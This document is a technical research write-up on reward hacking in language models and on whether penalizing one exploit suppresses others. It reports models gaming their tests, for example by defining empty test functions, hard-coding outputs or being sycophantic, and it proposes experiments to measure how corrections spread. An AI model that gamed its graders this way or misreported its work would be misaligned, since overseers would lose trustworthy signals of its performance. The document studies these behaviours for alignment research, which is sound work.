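1. They wrote 15 system prompts, from "You are a helpful assistant" to more unusual characters, and measured how far each one moved a model from its default. To do this they ran 10,000 pieces of web text through the model under each prompt and averaged the activations at the last input token. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between this average and the one for the default prompt.
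2. Under each prompt, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of four habits: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy and reward hacking. With two base models, this came to 120 fine-tuned models.
3. They tested every fine-tuned model under its own training prompt and under the others.
4. They computed narrowness, which is the rate of the habit under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. A habit that appears in 60% of answers under its own prompt and 10% under the others has a narrowness of 50 points.

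The further a prompt was from the default before training, the narrower the habit was. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues offer distance as a way to rank training contexts, not as an estimate of how far a given habit will spread. When they replaced some of a trained model's activations with the untrained model's, they found that narrow habits depended more on the system prompt's tokens, while broad habits depended more on the tokens that open every assistant reply.

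Another experiment moved prompts closer to the default. A model was trained under a "playful mentor" prompt to answer web text as it would with no prompt, and then taught to reward hack under the playful prompt. Narrowness fell from 18.5 points to −0.1, so the hacking was no longer confined to that prompt. This is good evidence that closeness to the default causes the hacking to spread, though not all of the effect is specific to the default persona. Training the playful prompt to imitate other characters, such as an angel or a competitor, also reduced narrowness, to between 7 and 12 points.

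Zhao and colleagues used the idea to prevent an exploit in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could pass by defining its own empty test function. They rewarded the model under a "programmer" prompt while adding a small KL penalty on changes to its answers under the default prompt.

| Training | Hacking under the training prompt | Hacking under a prompt that forbids it | Correct solutions under the training prompt |
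|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 49.8% | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| With ordinary KL regularization | 0% | 0% | 40.7% |
| With KL regularization on the default prompt only | 0.2% | 0% | 44.2% |

The hierarchy predicts that protecting the default persona would confine the hacking to the programmer prompt, but the hacking nearly disappeared there too. The paper suggests that a model with a protected default rarely tries the exploit, so reinforcement learning gets few chances to reward it. If so, the experiment is better evidence about whether a model finds the exploit than about whether it can confine the exploit to one context. The accuracy figures varied by several points between runs. The hacking rate counts only attempts whose solution was wrong, so it omits any that replaced the tests and also solved the problem.

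None of these models received a penalty for an exploit they already used. If the hierarchy also applies to penalties, a penalty given under a generic prompt should affect behaviour more broadly than one given inside a specialized agent's instructions. The results of MacDiarmid and colleagues fit this only partly. Ordinary chat is about as close to the default persona as training can get, yet safety training in chat left much of the agentic misbehaviour in place. This may be because the models had learned to hack during agentic work, so some of the habit belonged to a local persona that a change in the default could not reach. Zhao and colleagues tested only fixed system prompts, so their results don't show whether the relationship holds for contexts that build up over a conversation.

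### A habit that escaped its prompt

In one commercial case, a system prompt did not confine a behaviour to its context, though developers might have expected it to. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, switched on by its own system prompt, and the reward for that personality happened to favour metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere, which makes the behaviour look strongly tied to the Nerdy prompt.

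But OpenAI found that creature mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. In a softmax, equal proportional growth in a rare behaviour means that its score rose by about the same amount in both contexts. The effect of training had therefore spread almost completely to the context without the prompt, and the large difference in how often the habit appeared must have come from the prompt itself or from earlier training. OpenAI also found many creature metaphors, some written by earlier models, in the supervised fine-tuning data. Part of the spread may therefore have come from the model copying those examples, which would not happen in a single run of reinforcement learning.

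Good behaviour can also spread to places where it does harm, as a rule against touching test files would if a model applied it to tasks that require editing them. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples that were all appropriate in their own domain, then tested the models in a related domain where the same behaviour was wrong. On questions of gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

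### When the training prompts never change

Contextual gating can also make a broad correction look narrow. Corrective training usually has constant features, such as one system prompt, one answer format or one file layout, and the model can tie any change in its behaviour to them. This is called conditionalization. The correction may then not appear in tests that lack those features.

In the toy model with *s* = 3, penalizing A under one prompt suppresses both A and B, but the effect on both is weaker under a new prompt. B almost vanishes under the training prompt but falls only from 10% to 6% under the new one, where A falls only from 30% to 16%. An experimenter who measures A only under the training prompt and B only under the new one could mistake the effect of changing the prompt for a weak effect on the unpenalized exploit.

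Even small changes in the prompt can have this effect. In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned Qwen models on bad medical advice, insecure code or reward hacking. A version trained with Qwen's standard system prompt and tested with another neutral prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", showed noticeably less emergent misalignment than a version trained and tested with the same prompt. Some fixed prompts unrelated to the task, such as a description of a character, also suppressed misalignment. But when the researchers trained a model to answer in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant prompts made both habits spread further to new kinds of question. Most of these results come from single training runs.

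The cheating that Ward and colleagues' model learned on puzzles hardly spread to prompts that looked different, perhaps as much because of the difference in prompts as the difference in exploits. The effect of Khalifa and colleagues' penalty is more impressive because it had to carry over to a different context as well as a different exploit.

Prompts also affect models that have had no special training, and a measure of gating should allow for this. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), researchers define the strength of a cue as

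[*U*(*M*, *P*) − *U*(*M*, *N*)] − [*U*(*M*₀, *P*) − *U*(*M*₀, *N*)],

where *U* is the rate of the unwanted behaviour, *M* the trained model, *M*₀ the model before fine-tuning, *P* the prompt with the cue and *N* a neutral prompt. If a cue raises misbehaviour from 1% to 10% in the trained model and from 0% to 4% in the original, its strength is 5 points, not 9.

The measured strength of a cue also depends on the scale. Suppose training doubles a behaviour under both prompts, from 10% to 20% with the cue and from 1% to 2% without it. The formula gives the cue a strength of 9 points. But the odds of the behaviour grew by a factor of 2.25 with the cue and 2.02 without it, so on that scale training affected both contexts almost equally. The goblins are a real example of this.

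Developers can weaken conditionalization by varying the contexts of the corrective data. Dymkiewicz and colleagues fine-tuned six models on data in which 95% of the examples combined a wanted habit with an unwanted one, such as historical detail with dangerous advice about extreme sports, and came with a prompt asking for the unwanted habit. The other 5% were clean. When the same clean answers appeared under many different prompts instead of a single neutral one, the models showed the unwanted habit less in other contexts, on average.

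Repeating those few clean examples until they made up a quarter of the training reduced leakage further, to about the level achieved with five to ten times as many distinct clean examples. Leakage rose substantially when mixed examples were wrongly sorted as clean, but hardly changed when clean examples were wrongly sorted as mixed. The equivalent for a penalty would be to apply it under many prompts, formats and kinds of task. An exploit that the monitor missed in some of those contexts would be like a mixed example sorted as clean.

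## Which observations would tell the accounts apart?

Every account predicts that the penalized exploit disappears from the training tasks, so evidence to distinguish them has to come from exploits, prompts and internal features that the penalty did not directly address. In the table, "local patch" means narrow suppression, and "similarity-graded change" means a correction that spreads most to behaviour the model represents as similar to the exploit.

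| Observation | Local patch | Similarity-graded change | Persona shift | Changed belief about the grader | Contextual gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of unpenalized exploits | Unchanged, after allowing for redistribution | Similar exploits fall, dissimilar ones hardly change | All fall together | Only those the model expects the grader to catch fall | Any fall occurs only in contexts like training |
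| Distance from the penalized cases | No effect beyond close variants of A | Effect fades steadily | Little fading | Effect follows what the model thinks the grader checks | Effect stops where the training cues stop |
| Training-like cues present or absent | A stays away in both cases | Somewhat weaker effect without them | Same effect in both cases | Depends on whether a grader seems to be checking | Exploits return without them |
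| Beliefs about the grader reversed | No change | No change | No change | Exploits return, including A | No change |
| Internal features | Only features specific to A change | Shared features weaken in proportion to overlap | A persona feature weakens on every kind of task | Beliefs change, but the motive to follow them does not | Shared features weaken only when the cues are present |
| Relearning A | Fast, and A returns alone | Similar exploits return with A | Speed uncertain, but all exploits return together | Very fast, after a few rewarded uses | Very fast, because A survived in other contexts |

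No single row is enough to tell the accounts apart. For example, a persona shift and a changed belief can both bring every unpenalized exploit close to zero, and they can be distinguished only when the model's beliefs change again. Contextual gating can also occur alongside any of the other four accounts. The predictions about relearning are the least secure because they come from toy models.

### A clean experiment

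An experiment on how far a penalty spreads has to separate its effect from the rewards for other exploits:

1. Train a model until it regularly uses several exploits. Save a copy, and record how often it uses each exploit on each kind of task.
2. Penalize exploit A, using only tasks that give the model no opportunity to use the others.
3. Train another copy for the same number of steps on tasks that offer nothing to exploit, and leave a third copy untouched.
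4. Give all the copies new tasks on which every exploit is possible, and count what they do, with no reward and no further training.
5. Compare exploit B's rate with the redistribution baseline, at which the odds among the remaining options stay as they were.
6. Repeat with several random seeds, and again with B as the penalized exploit.

Getting a model to use several exploits is hard because reinforcement learning tends to settle on one. Each of the cheating models that Khalifa and colleagues examined relied almost entirely on a single method. Training on a mix of tasks that each allow a different exploit should prevent this. EleutherAI's collection of exploits would suit such a mix, and GPT-OSS would be a better starting model than Qwen 3. Yudelson and Ivanov already have versions of GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 whose hacking generalizes to new environments.

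The exploits must also be common before the penalty begins. Ward and colleagues' starting model cheated in four ways, but on only 4.7% of attempts in total. Under pure redistribution, removing the most frequent cheat, at 2.0%, would raise the next from 1.6% to 1.63%, a change too small for an experiment of ordinary size to detect.

In the second step, the penalized tasks have to lack whatever B needs, such as visible answers to copy. If the tasks allow B but don't reward it, training penalizes B as well. For example, if honest work earns 1 and both exploits earn 0, the average reward is 0.6, and the earlier formula *p*ⱼ(*r*ⱼ − *V*) gives B a push of 0.1 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.06. Anthropic applied this rule when it trained a model to exploit 51 known biases of a reward model. It held out five biases for testing and removed all training data in which any of the five applied or could have applied.

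The copy that trains on tasks with nothing to exploit shows how much cheating declines just because the model gets better at honest work. A model that never learned the exploits shows how much apparent cheating remains in the best case. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained such a model on a version of its coding environment with every loophole closed.

The redistribution baseline has to be calculated separately for each kind of task. Suppose that in half of the tasks the model uses A on 60% of attempts and never uses B, while in the other half it uses B on 20% of attempts and never uses A. Across all tasks the shares are 60% honest work, 30% A and 10% B, which would give a baseline of 14.3% for B. But if A disappears and nothing else changes, B stays at 10%, because the model never used both exploits on the same kind of task. Anyone who compared that 10% with the pooled baseline would wrongly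 conclude that the correction had spread to B.

Training with several seeds matters more than testing on many questions. When Ward and colleagues measured hard-coding after a penalty, the average over three runs had a standard error of about 10 points. With the same variation between runs, reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 33 runs. Comparing each penalized model with the copy saved just before its penalty should remove some of this variation.

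The tests should independently vary whether the prompt resembles the one used for the penalty and whether it invites exploits. A prompt that invites exploits can reveal one that the model still knows but no longer uses by default. The result can also mislead, because the model's response partly reflects obedience. Ward and colleagues point out that developers may not want a model that refuses to hack when the user explicitly asks it to. Without an invitation, rare exploits may not appear, so the tasks need to put some pressure on the model to cheat. The environment in *Shallow Beliefs* creates this pressure with 103 programming problems whose tests are deliberately wrong. A correct program fails these tests, so any program that passes has exploited something.

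### Three possible results

Suppose the experiment starts from the usual 60% honest work, 30% A and 10% B, with the same shares on every task. The penalty removes A, and B's rate on the new tasks could then be 14%, 7% or 1%.

At 14%, the model still makes six honest attempts for every use of B. This supports a local patch, at least between these two exploits. The penalty may still have reduced some exploit more similar to A than B is. If the new tasks also came with an unfamiliar prompt, the correction may have spread to B only under the old prompt, so the experimenters would need to check that A is absent under the new one.

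At 7%, the model makes about 13 honest attempts for every use of B, so the odds of B have fallen by a factor of 2.2. In the model of overlapping features, with A's odds cut by a factor of 100, this corresponds to an overlap of about 0.17, as expected from a change that scales with similarity to A. But the average could also be 7% if B fell to zero in half the runs and stayed at 14% in the rest, which would suggest that training can reach two different solutions. A reward-seeking model could also use B 7% of the time without caring any less about reward. With the motive strength used earlier (*w* of about 3.2), it would only have to believe that the grader now catches B a quarter of the time.

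At 1%, the odds of B have fallen by a factor of 16.5. A local patch can't easily explain this, since the penalized tasks never gave the model a chance to use B. Something that A and B share must have changed, but it might be a persona, a feature specific to tampering with code, or a belief that the grader catches B about 87% of the time. Testing a very different exploit, such as flattering the user, would help distinguish a persona from a code-specific feature. The experimenters should also check that the model still solves problems as well as before, because a model that has become worse at programming may also be worse at cheating.

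### Has anyone run it?

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that trained a model against some exploits and then tested it for others that had been neither rewarded nor penalized, though several come close.

The penalty that Khalifa and colleagues applied to number puzzles also reduced hard-coding on ordinary programming problems, compared with a model that reinforcement learning had rewarded for cheating. On one set of problems, the penalized model's hard-coding rate was still 15%, about five times the original model's, so the penalty may have prevented most of an increase without reducing the model's original tendency to hard-code.

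These rates also count cheats as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests. If a model with 40 honest passes and 20 cheats per hundred attempts improves to 60 honest passes and the same 20 cheats, the rate falls from 33% to 25% although the model cheats just as often. Khalifa and colleagues reasonably chose this measure, because a model too weak to pass any test would otherwise look honest. The clean experiment should report cheats as a share of both passing solutions and all attempts.

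Beigi and colleagues measured exploits other than the one their auditor had learned to detect, but the auditor also scored those answers and may have penalized the other exploits directly.

*MiRL* (2026) tested whether a correction carries over to new cases of the same misbehaviour. It trained command-line agents against specific errors found in their own runs. For each of four misbehaviours, it then sampled the model 16 times from each of 20 new situations in which the model had gone wrong. Three of the four became less frequent, whether judged by the language model used in training or by a different one, so the agents had probably not just learned to satisfy their own judge. A clean experiment could also use a second judge, but these results don't cover kinds of error that the training did not target.

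*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* gives evidence on the opposite situation, in which other exploits still earn reward. In its counselling task, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% when the reward model was the only signal. With evolving penalties, the share grew in the same way until a penalty targeted this pattern, so penalties on other patterns evidently did little to slow it. This is consistent with each penalty suppressing only the exploit it targets, but the reward model kept favouring "Okay", which could have hidden a modest broader effect.

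The benchmark of penalties and screening in *Steering RL Training* has only one loophole, so it cannot show whether correcting one exploit also reduces others. The design closest to a held-out test is Anthropic's 2024 experiment, which trained away sycophancy and then measured reward tampering. EleutherAI's setup already separates training exploits from test exploits, and it could provide such a test if a penalty simply replaced the examples that taught hacking.

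### Transfer against distance

Measuring how a correction weakens with distance from A requires several unpenalized exploits at different distances. The method that Li and colleagues applied to bad advice could be adapted for this. Before the penalty, the experimenters would average the model's activations on attempts that use A, then measure how far its activations on attempts at each other exploit lie from that average. After the penalty, they would plot the fall in each exploit's log-odds against its distance. A persona shift predicts a large fall at every distance, a similarity-graded change predicts a slope, and a local patch predicts almost no fall beyond the closest variants of A. Li and colleagues found a strong slope for harmful answers after training on bad advice, but they did not penalize anything.

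With only three exploits, a perfect ranking by distance would arise by chance one time in six, so the test needs many more exploits. It also needs to control for how much opportunity each task gives the model to cheat. Li and colleagues found that more open-ended prompts were closer to the training data for medical, financial and sports advice, though not to the insecure code. Part of an apparent effect of distance could therefore come from how much room a prompt leaves for misbehaviour. Similarly, tasks that resemble the penalized ones may offer more ways to cheat.

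Scoring errors also add noise. The language model's scores for answers in Li and colleagues' study correlated only moderately with human ratings, at about 0.6. Raw percentages would also be misleading, since an exploit that occurs in 1% of attempts cannot fall by more than one percentage point. Log-odds avoid that problem but are unreliable when counts are very small.

### Comparing a narrow and a broad correction

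Soligo and colleagues compared a narrow and a broad way for a model to learn bad medical advice, and found the broad one more efficient at equal norm and more stable under noise. To run the same comparison for a penalty, experimenters could train a broad model by penalizing every exploit they know, and a narrow model by penalizing only A and adding a KL term that preserves its behaviour on other tasks, including cheating. They would scale both changes to the same size, add noise, and see which suppresses A more reliably. They would then remove the KL term and keep penalizing A alone to see whether the narrow model drifts toward the broad one.

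Each of these measurements is harder in reinforcement learning than it was for medical advice, because there is no fixed set of answers on which to compute a loss. The experimenters have to sample new attempts at every size and noise level and count how often A occurs. If A occurs in 1% of attempts, a thousand attempts contain about ten uses, give or take three.

The drift test can also fail completely, because the penalty no longer applies once A has gone, and the narrow model will then stay where it is even if the broad solution is simpler. The experimenters would have to restart the test from a point where A still occurs, for instance by shrinking the learned change. The pair would also have to have the same number of flagged attempts, because a model penalized for more exploits receives more correction.

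### Adding behaviour that must not change

In the toy model with a shared feature, the breadth of a correction depends on which legitimate work training protects. The table gives B's predicted share after a penalty that cuts the odds of A by a factor of 100, for two strengths *s* of the shared feature.

| Legitimate behaviour that training protects | B's share if *s* = 3 | B's share if *s* = 0.5 |
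|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 6% |
| Rerunning the tests and reworking the program until they pass | 14% | 14% |
| Repairing a faulty test when the user asks | 0.2% | 0.2% |

To test this, experimenters would apply the same penalty in three training runs, each with different accompanying tasks. The nearest precedent is Liu and colleagues' addition of harmless requests to refusal training. A persona account without a shared aim would not predict the difference between the last two rows.

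The extra tasks must not reward exploits, or B will rise for that reason alone. They also give the model more practice at honest work, so each version needs the same total amount of training. A KL term is a risky way to protect behaviour. It largely kept Zhao and colleagues' model from learning an exploit, but if a model already cheats, its old answers include cheating, which the KL term preserves.

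### Reversing beliefs about the grader

If a correction changed only the model's beliefs, changing those beliefs again should undo it. Contrastive SDF, which Højmark and colleagues developed, could be used to change them. One copy of the corrected model would train on invented documents in which the grader accepts shortcuts and the users want honest work, and another copy on documents with these preferences swapped.

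Højmark and colleagues have not run this after a penalty. However, their result on broken promises held up in a second honesty test, in which o3 faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

If the exploits don't return, the model may not have absorbed the documents. *Shallow Beliefs* trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct, but this did not protect the model against emergent misalignment from reward hacking. The test therefore also needs to check whether the corrected model follows a harmless preference of the invented grader, such as a coding style. If it doesn't, we can't conclude anything about exploits from the test.

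If the exploits return, the documents may have prompted them by describing them, so the documents should not describe any exploit in detail. A control set of documents could mention shortcuts just as often without saying who approves of them.

Asking the model about its grader is not a substitute for this test. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) scored models separately on how well they understood their grader when probed and on how often they hacked. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score for understanding, 0.82, but its hack rate of 0.48 was lower than that of the other instruction-tuned models. The paper suggests that safety behaviour partly held the hacking back. A model can therefore understand its grader better than other models do and still exploit it less often, and a penalty could reduce hacking without reducing that understanding.

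### Measuring or removing a shared feature

If a penalty weakens something that A and B share, the change should be visible inside the model on tasks where A is impossible. Measuring it requires a direction in the activations that keeps its meaning during training. Wu and Tang checked this for three concepts, including taking shortcuts. They extracted each concept's direction from the model before reinforcement learning, after ordinary reinforcement learning, and after reinforcement learning that allowed hacking. Each later direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original.

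A direction found before the penalty should therefore still be usable afterwards, although Wu and Tang did not test this. Because the direction is stable, it will probably look the same under every account, but how strongly the model's attempts register along it can differ.

Averaging over all attempts can give the wrong answer. Beigi and colleagues found that exploitative outputs formed a separate group, which grew to between 26% and 42% of the total depending on the task. If a penalty removes the attempts that used A, the average score on the cheating direction falls even if the remaining cheats score the same as before. Experimenters should therefore compare honest attempts only with honest attempts, and uses of B only with uses of B.

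Removing the direction tests whether the model uses it. If removing it reduces both exploits in the unpenalized copy, they probably depend on something in common, and a further test could check whether the penalty weakened it. The direction must come from the same model, because Li and colleagues found that a direction from a model trained on different data raised misalignment. The test also needs random directions as a control, as in Nadaf's experiments, since any large edit can disrupt behaviour.

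Another version of the test could use GRAFT, which confines what a model learns from flagged cheating to a removable set of neurons. Experimenters would route only the attempts that use A, on tasks where B is impossible, then delete the set and measure B. Ward and colleagues came close to this test when they deleted the set and hard-coding returned to about its original rate. Deletion alone is not enough, since the same architecture without routing cheated on roughly 80% of agentic coding tasks when a prompt asked for exploits. This method measures what a model learned along with A, which may differ from what a later penalty on A would remove. Developers also have to install the extra neurons before the exploit develops.

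### How quickly does the exploit return?

In the relearning test, the developers remove the penalty, let A earn reward again and count the training steps until it returns. If the penalty only hid the exploit, the model should relearn A in fewer steps than a model that never had it would need to learn it. The difference in steps measures how much of A survived the penalty.

The count depends heavily on how often the corrected model still tries A. Under the rule Lyu and colleagues found, an exploit takes over after roughly 280 steps divided by its expected number of rewarded uses per step. With 256 attempts per step and a reward for every use, A would return after about 110 steps from a rate of 1% and about 1,100 steps from 0.1%. At a rate of zero it would never return, whatever remained inside the model. The comparison model must therefore start with the same rate of A. Alternatively, both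 models could first see a few written examples of A, though the examples would teach some of the behaviour.

If a penalty suppressed an exploit by changing a belief, the exploit should return faster when rewarded again than if the penalty had weakened a habit. In the toy model where an option's score is *h* + *w* · *b*, a gradient step that raises the habit *h* by some amount raises the belief *b* by *w* times as much, and the score multiplies that change by *w* again. The change in belief therefore moves the score *w*² times as far as the change in habit, or about ten times as far with *w* at about 3.2. That factor depends on the invented scales, but a return after very few rewarded uses would suggest a changed belief. It would not prove one, because contextual gating also predicts a quick return.

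In the closest experiment, Rao and colleagues alternated risky and safe financial advice, though their main result concerns whether misalignment returns rather than how much faster it returns the second time. They also found an artefact of answer length, and a similar one could arise here. If honest attempts in the penalty phase are much longer than uses of A, the model may learn to write long answers, and A may seem to be permanently gone.

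How quickly A returns can also depend on how easily the model learns anything. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that networks gradually lose the ability to adapt during continued training, and other work showing that aligned models tend to revert toward their pretraining behaviour. The first effect would slow A's return and the second might speed it up, whether or not the penalty had reached a shared disposition. Teaching both models an unrelated habit, such as a new coding style, would show whether one of them learns more slowly in general.

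Which other exploits return with A is probably more informative than how quickly A returns. If the penalty suppressed only A, rewarding A again should bring back only A. If it weakened a feature or persona that the exploits share, B should also return, in proportion to the overlap. B must still go unrewarded during the retraining, because otherwise its return would only show the effect of rewarding it.
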